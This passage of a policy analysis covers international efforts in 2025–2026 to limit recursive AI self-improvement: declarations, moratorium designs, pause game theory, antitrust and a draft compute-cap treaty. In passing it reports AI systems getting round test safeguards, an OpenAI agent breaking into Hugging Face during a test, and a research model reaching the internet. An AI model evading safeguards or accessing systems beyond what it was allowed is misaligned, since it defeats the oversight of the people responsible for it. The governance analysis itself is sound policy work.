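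More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed at the launch, and the totals have since passed 300 and 90. The signatories include people at companies that a limit would affect, such as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. The Chinese AI company Z.ai signed as an organisation.

Self-improvement appears in the campaign's list of possible red lines, which are examples rather than specific demands, but not in the call itself. The red line would prohibit AI systems capable of significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization". The campaign credits the idea to Chinese and American scientists but leaves out the human assistance that their Beijing statement also required, so human approval alone might be enough.

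The campaign later held six workshops in five countries, where the same six dangers kept coming up: help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. Self-improvement would fit under loss of control but isn't listed separately.

A year later, on 24 September 2026, CeSIA and The Future Society joined a third group in issuing a more specific call, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely". The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and they want governments to use those limits to establish a common threshold that outsiders verify. They also want an independent authority that can make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally. Auditors would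 decide what to test and could publish their findings.

Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, said at a conference the next day that as AI replaces people in more of the process, it becomes extremely difficult to ensure that a system has the objective its makers want (El Cronista, *AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*).

OpenAI had accepted the same principle for fully autonomous RSI that week, so the company and the campaigners disagree mainly about who decides when it is safe. The statement describes RSI only as AI that improves itself and gives no figure for the common threshold. Somebody would still have to choose that figure, since the companies' own thresholds differ widely. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed the statement, but no leading AI company had.

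### What governments have signed

Three days before the civil society statement, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), whose text the President of the Republic of Finland published. Finland and Norway led the effort. The leaders warn that AI systems have recently got round test safeguards and gained access to real-world systems, and they make three demands:

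- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN member states should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an international institution, which could convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

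The leaders don't mention self-improvement, although governments could later define one of those thresholds to cover it. Testing before deployment is poorly suited to this, because a model can spend months helping to build its successor inside a company before the public sees it, if the company releases it at all. The leaders don't specify whether "deployment" includes use inside the company. If it doesn't, the test could come after the model has already helped build its successor. The civil society groups closed this gap by naming internal deployment.

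The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories at the launch, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that 32 countries and the European Commission had signed by late November.

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, executives, researchers and others for a meeting that ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The first countries to back it were France, Canada, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten companies joined them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American Treasury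 secretary took part in the meeting.

The companies' promises are more relevant to self-improvement than their general wording suggests. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes commitments by developers to disclose known risks, make it easier for independent experts to evaluate their models, strengthen internal oversight and have a way to shut models down. Evaluations would focus particularly on malicious use, such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and on loss of control. A company that kept all these promises would be better able to notice and stop a self-improvement loop it could no longer control. But the signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common risk limits.

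CeSIA complained that the Paris Call had no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, made the same criticism in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. He did not object to the contents, but said such texts had never worked without regulators to follow them up. California's use of the Seoul promises shows that voluntary commitments can lead to law, but it also supports his point, since it took a legislature to make them compulsory.

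Two weeks after the meeting, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the call's principles to get access to markets, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. By then, he said, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Making market access conditional could work for finished products. Speakers at the September conference argued that frontier models are so expensive to train that companies would rather meet the strictest standard than build a different model for each country. But unless the condition also covered how a model was made, a developer could meet it for the models it sold while unreleased ones went on building their successors.

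Macron was speaking at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. Its hosts, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley, issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

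At the same summit, Guterres asked countries to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists its six elements: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries putting these measures into practice. Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation.

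The Bridgetown call has less backing than the leaders' call or the Paris Call because governments did not negotiate it. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* described it as a political appeal by the hosts, without firm funding, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. It was also unclear which countries would formally support it.

Mottley wanted something more concrete for her own country, the right to cut off an AI model in an emergency as a condition of buying it. That might protect Barbados from a model it already uses, but would give the country no say in how the developer builds the next one.

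### The gap between them

| Declaration | Signatories | Main request | Provisions relevant to self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, September 2025 | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | An enforceable agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 | None in the call; one example in the campaign's list |
| Leaders' call, 21 September 2026 | 32 countries and the European Commission | Testing, common standards and an international institution | Not mentioned, but capability thresholds could include it |
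| *Statement on RSI 2026*, 24 September 2026 | 22 organisations and nine individuals | A limit on RSI, with independent enforcement | The central demand |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | Common evaluations, incident alerts and ways to shut models down | Evaluations cover loss of control |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November 2026 | Issued by the UN Secretary-General and Barbados | Investment in AI capacity in the Global South | Participants urged human control of frontier models |

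The leaders want to know what AI companies are doing and to have somewhere to meet when that work becomes dangerous. The civil society groups want governments to stop a particular kind of research from going too far. A government could do everything the leaders call for and still allow fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, provided the developer tested the resulting model before deployment.

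The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that signed the civil society statement, has criticised governments for this. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), welcomed the proposal for an international institution as one of several "excellent first steps". He wants countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, as the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. He also warned governments not to shield the companies from liability. The Paris Call, six weeks later, left the question of liability open, since its signatories promised both legal certainty for companies and protection for people harmed by large-scale failures.

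In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, the institute's president, Aguirre (2026), goes much further, asking every country to license AI systems before their development and release, make executives criminally liable if those systems cause significant harm, halt the development of RSI, and close its market to companies that can't meet basic safety requirements. Most signatories of the leaders' call have no frontier developer to license or halt, so closing their markets is the measure they could use against foreign companies.

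### The case for starting broad

There are good reasons to leave self-improvement out of a first declaration. The term has no settled definition, so governments that signed a ban now might find they had agreed to different things. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* also finds no consensus among experts on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause.

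Broad wording also makes it easier to recruit countries. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said when he signed the leaders' call that countries must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground and involve more nations. The Global Call's organisers similarly left the definitions of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

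The ozone treaties show how a broad agreement can lead to specific limits. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer without limiting any chemical. At the same conference they asked for talks on chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals damaging it, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set the first cuts. But the Vienna Convention was a binding treaty with a procedure for adding protocols. The leaders' call has no such procedure and no date by which anyone must propose a threshold for self-improvement. Its signatories could add both with little effort and without settling the definition first.

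### The end-of-2026 deadline

By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement on red lines that the Global Call had asked for by the end of the year, and they were almost certain to miss the deadline. In late November, HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream", with the United States and China competing for the lead. President Trump had told the General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI.

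The campaign had also proposed more modest steps for the end of 2026. The General Assembly could pass a resolution welcoming a set of red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing governments could issue a ministerial statement launching talks on a binding treaty. The leaders' call comes closest to the ministerial statement, but its signatories agreed only to explore an institution and did not open treaty talks. At Bridgetown, Guterres gave countries another year to develop his framework, which would not be binding even if they finished it on time.

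## Moratoria and conditional pauses

A moratorium suspends an activity for a set time or until certain conditions hold. Because it can end, governments and companies can support one without agreeing that the activity is always wrong. Since October 2025, scientists, AI company employees and chief executives have called for several kinds of pause or slowdown in advanced AI. Most of these calls leave out details that would determine whether a pause worked.

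### The parts of a moratorium

Anyone drafting a moratorium has to settle five things:

- **What stops.** Halting all frontier training would be easier to observe than halting only the use of AI in AI research, but it would cost developers far more.
- **What triggers it.** The pause can begin at once, on a fixed date, or after an event such as an accident or a model reaching a capability threshold.
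- **Who declares it.** If each company decides whether the trigger has occurred, the company keenest to continue has the most reason to decide that it hasn't.
- **How long it lasts.** A fixed period is clear, but may run out before anyone has solved the problem.
- **What ends it, and who judges that.** A condition that nobody can meet turns a pause into a permanent ban, and one that anybody can claim to have met turns it into a short delay.

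The broadest call, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), would ban work on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 700 prominent people signed at first, according to Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* (2025). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. By July 2026 there were more than 71,000 signatures. The two conditions for lifting the ban are clearer than those in most later calls, but the statement does not specify who would judge whether they have been met.

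In its June 2026 warning, Anthropic asked only for the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. The company expected to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it did not propose terms for any of these.

Employees of the leading companies took up the idea on 28 July in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stresses that they wanted those tools in case a slowdown became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks helped people with different views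 of the danger to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

More than 1,300 people eventually signed, but *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) calls their request vague. Two weeks earlier, Nobel laureates and other experts meeting in Rome had been more specific about self-improvement. Their declaration recommends preventing fully automated RSI "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". This ban is conditional, and developers could meet the condition by showing that they had those means.

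On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed (Khaleej Times, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO*, 2026). Altman promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI, but The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* found it unclear how far any of the companies would limit themselves.

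Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, those countries' governments would try to reach agreements with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

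| Call | What stops | Trigger | Who declares it | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | None; the ban would start at once | Not specified | No limit | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, in part or whole | Not specified | Developers in several countries, together | Temporarily | Not specified |
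| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei, supported by Altman and Musk, September 2026 | Nothing entirely; capabilities improve more slowly | Already met, in Amodei's view | Companies, then governments | Amodei hopes to gain a year or two | No overall condition |
| Anthropic's waiting period, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | The end of the model's training | Anthropic | 14 days | The 14 days run out |

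The last row is the only one with every part filled in, and it has the shortest pause. In *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, Parekh (2026) notes that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for a law with the same design. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals assume that each wait delays the whole schedule, but a company could use the previous model for research in the meantime, so the real delay might be shorter.

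Amodei still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to negotiate a slowdown with China. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead would last.

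### The case against slowing down

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, and Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, think companies can make AI safe without slowing down together. In Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, Huang calls speed versus safety a "false choice" and says that market forces already keep companies in check. He wants companies to move as fast as they can, but to stop and fix a product when they think it is unsafe.

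Zuckerberg argues that customers will prefer AI agents they can trust, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind, and one whose models cause harm may have to pay for it. He says Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns without any agreement with its rivals. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) places his position close to Huang's.

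This works best when a fault hurts the people who buy the product and the company can fix it before much harm occurs. It works less well for self-improvement, which can go wrong inside a company before there is anything to sell. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, and no customer could have prevented that by choosing a different chatbot. Liability also stops deterring a company once the possible damage exceeds everything it owns.

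Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia's customers would need fewer chips in a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that regulation would protect established companies such as Anthropic, because its costs would be harder for newcomers to bear.

### What OpenAI's pauses involved

OpenAI paused some work twice in 2026, which gives Huang and Zuckerberg evidence that a company will act alone. The first pause, announced on 18 August, lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning. The second came after a research model reached the internet and ran from 20 September to 1 October. It covered training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, as OpenAI explained in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

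During and after these pauses, OpenAI changed how it trains models. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A developer can therefore stop the computers quickly, but only if somebody has the authority to give the order and has noticed a problem, which took days after the Hugging Face break-in.

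The pauses are weaker evidence about an international moratorium. OpenAI decided what to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume, and its rivals did not have to stop with it. A two-week pause is also a small loss to a company that expects to keep its position, while a two-year pause would give competitors much more time to overtake it.

### Two developers and a pause

An example shows why a developer might refuse to pause even if it wants everyone to pause. Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must choose whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, the second is B's, and T is what a developer gains by racing alone.

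| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| A races | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B both do better if they both pause than if they both race. But A also has to consider how likely B is to pause. If that probability is p, A can expect 3p from pausing, since it gets 3 if B pauses and nothing otherwise. It can expect Tp + (1 − p) from racing.

If the payoff from racing alone is 4, the expected payoff from racing is 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than the expected payoff from pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because A and B should each race whatever they expect the other to do, even though both racing gives them 1 each and both pausing would give them 3 each.

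If racing alone has a payoff of 2, perhaps because a developer that wins the race may lose control of what it has built, the expected payoff of racing is 1 + p. Pausing has an expected payoff of 3p, which is higher when p is above one half, so each developer would prefer to pause if it is more than 50% confident that the other will.

The dispute over a slowdown is partly about what AI companies would gain from pausing or racing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing even if the others pause. Anthropic's promise to pause if others verifiably did the same better fits a game in which each company prefers to pause if the others do. But Anthropic also warns that the incentive to cheat would be "enormous", so it doesn't assume that its rivals see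 the payoffs as it does.

American leaders talk as if the prize for racing alone were very large. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes President Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that if China took the lead, "Nothing else would matter". According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. A research centre at Fudan University had already been suspicious of the June proposal. Its *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out how soon the proposal followed Anthropic's reported filing to sell shares. Chinese readers who see a pause as a trick have little reason to expect American companies to keep it.

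In the second game, one side alone can make the pause fail. If A thinks racing alone is worth 4, it will race. If B knows what A thinks, it will race too, even if it thinks racing alone is worth only 2, because it would get 1 for racing and 0 for pausing alone.

A treaty would therefore serve a different purpose in each case. If both sides believe the figure is 2, the treaty mainly has to reassure them by letting each check that the other has stopped. Quick detection also helps by limiting the loss if that trust is misplaced. If A could notice B's cheating early enough to resume and get 0.5 instead of 0, it would need to be only a third confident that B would comply, rather than half.

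If either side believes the payoff from cheating is 4, reassurance isn't enough, and the treaty must also reduce that payoff. Reducing it to 2 would take an expected penalty of 2. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the actual penalty would have to be 4, equal to the whole payoff. The penalty must also take effect before the winner becomes too powerful to punish, so governments might prefer to withhold chips early rather than impose sanctions later.

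Governments could also try to change what rivals believe. The New Indian Express describes a model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which one developer leads and another lags. In one of the model's four cases, the leader would pause but the laggard would race to catch up. According to the newspaper, the two can leave that case if the laggard comes to expect a worse catastrophe, but cutting off its chips doesn't help them do so. The newspaper criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips and only one sentence about sharing incident data with China. Export controls might still gain time, but incident data could persuade a laggard that winning alone is worth less than it thought.

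### The antitrust problem

American companies that agreed to pause could be sued under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A joint delay to better products could count as such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported their claim that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The subscribers would have to prove an agreement, and executives can endorse each other's opinions without making one.

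Good intentions may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the claim that competition itself was dangerous and left any exception to Congress.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies share test results or safety methods. It would be less useful for an agreement to delay releasing better models, which is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

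In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to set up such an agreement immediately, calling it a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework". As state legislators, they cannot exempt the companies from federal law.

A law that imposed the same pause on every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with each other. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, so the employees' July request to Washington is legally safer than a private pact between their employers. A treaty could work the same way once each government had written it into domestic law.

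### How a pause could end

Before agreeing to a pause, governments would also want to know how they could get out of it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this question for a hypothetical agreement between NATO members and China to cap the compute used to train any AI model. The earlier treaties Finke reviewed, on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, mostly regulate how a dissatisfied country can leave. None of them lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose.

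Finke uses four standards to grade seven kinds of condition for loosening or ending an agreement to pause: whether the condition tracks a real fall in the danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell when it holds (verifiability), how much freedom it leaves each country, and whether similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
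| No condition in the text; all parties must consent to end it | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A country may leave after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
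| The parties write the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

No condition for ending a pause is both highly accurate and easy to verify. The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses a form of scientific consensus on safety, which is the most accurate condition but is hard to establish when experts disagree about how much weight to give different dangers. An absence of incidents is easier to check, but it mostly shows that the models already in use are safe and is little evidence that the more capable models forbidden by the agreement would be. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

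Finke gives an example of a misleading safety test. People spent 3,000 hours in all trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If governments had made the first result the condition for ending a pause, they would have lifted it too early.

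Finke recommends leaving the exact condition until later:

- The limits apply for five years, during which the parties set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing them.
- The conditions must cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
- If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
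- A country may withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

The notice period is based on how quickly a frontier data centre can be built. The fastest so far took about four months, so a country that saw an outsider starting one could leave the agreement in time to stay ahead. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no country outside the agreement could develop frontier AI, because countries have used withdrawal clauses in disputed ways. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other parties still don't recognise the withdrawal.

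This is the most complete of the recent proposals, and postponing the exit condition is sensible when experts disagree about what safety would require. Its weakness is that a government that wanted to resume could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and let the agreement lapse at the end of the fifth year. Finke also warns that developers who expect a time limit to expire may spend the pause preparing to speed up.

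A cap on compute also doesn't stop AI systems from improving themselves by finding better ways to use it. If better methods tripled the efficiency of training every year, then after five years a developer under the same cap could do what would have taken 243 times as much compute at the start. The parties would have to lower the cap or also restrict automated research.

### Two earlier pauses

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The letter covered experiments that might make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and others that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Scientists were to wait until they had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain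 them, and they largely complied.

In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should stay on hold. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed guidelines in 1976.

The scientists had named particular experiments and planned a meeting to decide what came next, so nobody had to accept an indefinite halt. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funders who could require them to follow the rules. Commercial pressure was also low because the biotechnology industry had barely begun. AI companies could copy the narrow scope and the planned meeting, but their money comes from investors and customers who may want them to go faster.

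The other precedent came from a UN treaty body. In 1998 the US Department of Agriculture and a cotton-seed company patented a way to make crops produce sterile seeds, which would stop farmers from saving part of a harvest to plant the next year. In May 2000 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity recommended that governments not approve field tests until scientific data could justify them. They also advised against commercial use until open assessments had examined the effects on nature, farmers, food supplies and health.

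The decision was not legally binding, and the United States was not a party to the convention. Even so, the parties reaffirmed the pause in 2006, after some governments had pressed for case-by-case approval, and nobody has brought the seeds to market. The UN decision is only part of the reason. Farmers' groups had also campaigned against the technology, and the seed company Monsanto had promised in 1999 not to commercialise it.

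The sterile-seed pause has no expiry date, so its supporters don't have to win a vote every few years to keep it. Anyone who wants to end it has to produce the evidence first. Under Finke's plan, by contrast, the limits lapse unless the parties agree to continue them. An open-ended pause is safer if governments can't reach agreement later, but the great powers would probably find it harder to accept for AI than for a seed that few farmers wanted.

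The seed decision also stopped field tests and sales but not laboratory research. A similar rule for AI would take effect only at public release, which is too late to stop self-improvement inside a company. A pause would have to begin before the developer used a new model to help develop the next one.

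## A treaty that prohibits dangerous AI development

A treaty could settle in advance what AI development has to stop, who decides, and what happens to a country that carries on. Most calls for a pause leave these questions open. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose researchers argue that superintelligence built with current methods could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. The conference version, which Scher and colleagues published in July 2026, has the same compute limits. The drafters call many of their numbers guesses and say the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

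### Who would join, and what they could train

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the only initial members of its Executive Council, each with a veto. Other countries would join as ordinary parties. The drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

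Article I forbids the parties to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Lawyers could object that a ban based on this definition alone could not be applied until it was too late. Under the treaty, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is therefore legally presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to prove how much compute the developer had used.

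Article IV sets the limits, in arithmetic operations (FLOP):

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Prohibited |
| Anything else above 10²² | The developer reports the run in advance with its code and data, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |

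These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but the lower limit on further training is meant to prevent large changes to them.

The draft also controls the chips. Under Article V, any linked set of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared and monitored building within 120 days. Owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely. Article VI would track new chips from the factory onwards, normally block their sale to countries outside the agreement, and let the council cap annual production.

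The drafters chose 16 because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But their timetable doesn't fit the 120-day deadline. They expect authorities to register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day, 1,000 by day 10 and 100 by day 100, but to need until the second year to register the smallest.

The task has also grown since the draft. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 a single supplier, Broadcom, shipped AI chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s. That would be enough for 125,000 clusters at the 16-chip limit, though big data centres are much easier to find than small clusters. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, new computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months.

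The treaty makes exceptions for uses that its drafters consider safe. A technical body under the council could allow training runs above 10²⁴ for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving cars and medical technology. Companies could also keep running existing AI services, as long as inspectors could confirm that the chips weren't being used for anything forbidden.

### How the articles would reach self-improvement

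No article mentions recursive self-improvement, but the drafters want to halt AI progress before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Article IV limits the training run that would produce a successor system, and Article VIII restricts the research that would improve it. Both apply whether people or AI agents do the work, so regulators would not have to measure AI's share of the research or decide whether a manager's approval was genuine.

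The draft applies clearly to the four test cases used earlier to compare definitions. It counts any process that optimises an AI's parameters as training, so the spam filter and the insulin pump would be training all the time, but with far too little compute to need permission. The coding agent's company could not train a frontier model, even if an engineer had read and approved every line of the agent's code, and neither could the team of agents working without direction. The draft therefore prevents autonomous self-improvement through a ban that also covers most of the supervised work that leading companies now do.

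The treaty deals less clearly with systems that improve without further training. AI agents could make an existing model more capable by writing better instructions and software tools for it, without changing its parameters. The commentary says that Article VIII should cover advances in how people run trained models, but the article's list names only training methods and chips. Its general wording, which restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), might cover these advances too. Article XIII would let the technical body test models for such gains and propose tighter limits, but adding these advances to Article VIII's list would be safer.

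A bigger problem is that the models have changed. In August 2025 the drafters thought that existing models did not obviously seem capable of bringing superintelligence much closer through their own work. A year later, by Anthropic's index, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development. Article VIII would already ban using such a model for prohibited research. But the draft's monitoring focuses on detecting the training of new models, which is much easier than checking what existing ones are working on. The drafters warned that once AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them, and that this would be more invasive.

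### A fixed cap and better algorithms

Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap on compute every year, and the effect is easy to calculate:

equivalent compute after t years = cap × gᵗ

Here g is the factor by which training becomes more efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about six, based on the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, combined on a single scale. At that rate, after three years a training run at a fixed compute cap could do what would have taken 216 times as much compute at the start (6 × 6 × 6).

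Under a cap of 10²⁴ operations, that is equivalent to 2.16 × 10²⁶ operations today. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. So a developer that started with Anthropic's methods and obeyed the cap could match most of those models within about two years and seven months, and then surpass them.

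The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six for g, and Scher and colleagues use three. The table also includes 1.5, a guess at what g might be if restrictions on research mostly worked.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gain after three years | Time until a run at the cap equals 10²⁶ operations today | Time 16 H100s would need, after three years, to match a 10²⁴ run today |
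|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 11.4 years | 217 days |
| 2 times | 8 times | 6.6 years | 91 days |
| 3 times | 27 times | 4.2 years | 27 days |
| 6 times | 216 times | 2.6 years | 3.4 days |

The last column matters most for enforcement, because 16 H100s is the largest cluster that anyone could run without monitoring. Such a cluster would now need two years to match a forbidden run. After three years of sixfold annual progress, it would need less than four days, and a single H100 would need 54 days. The technical body could lower the cap to compensate, but by then the cap would have to be about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below the level at which monitoring now starts under the draft.

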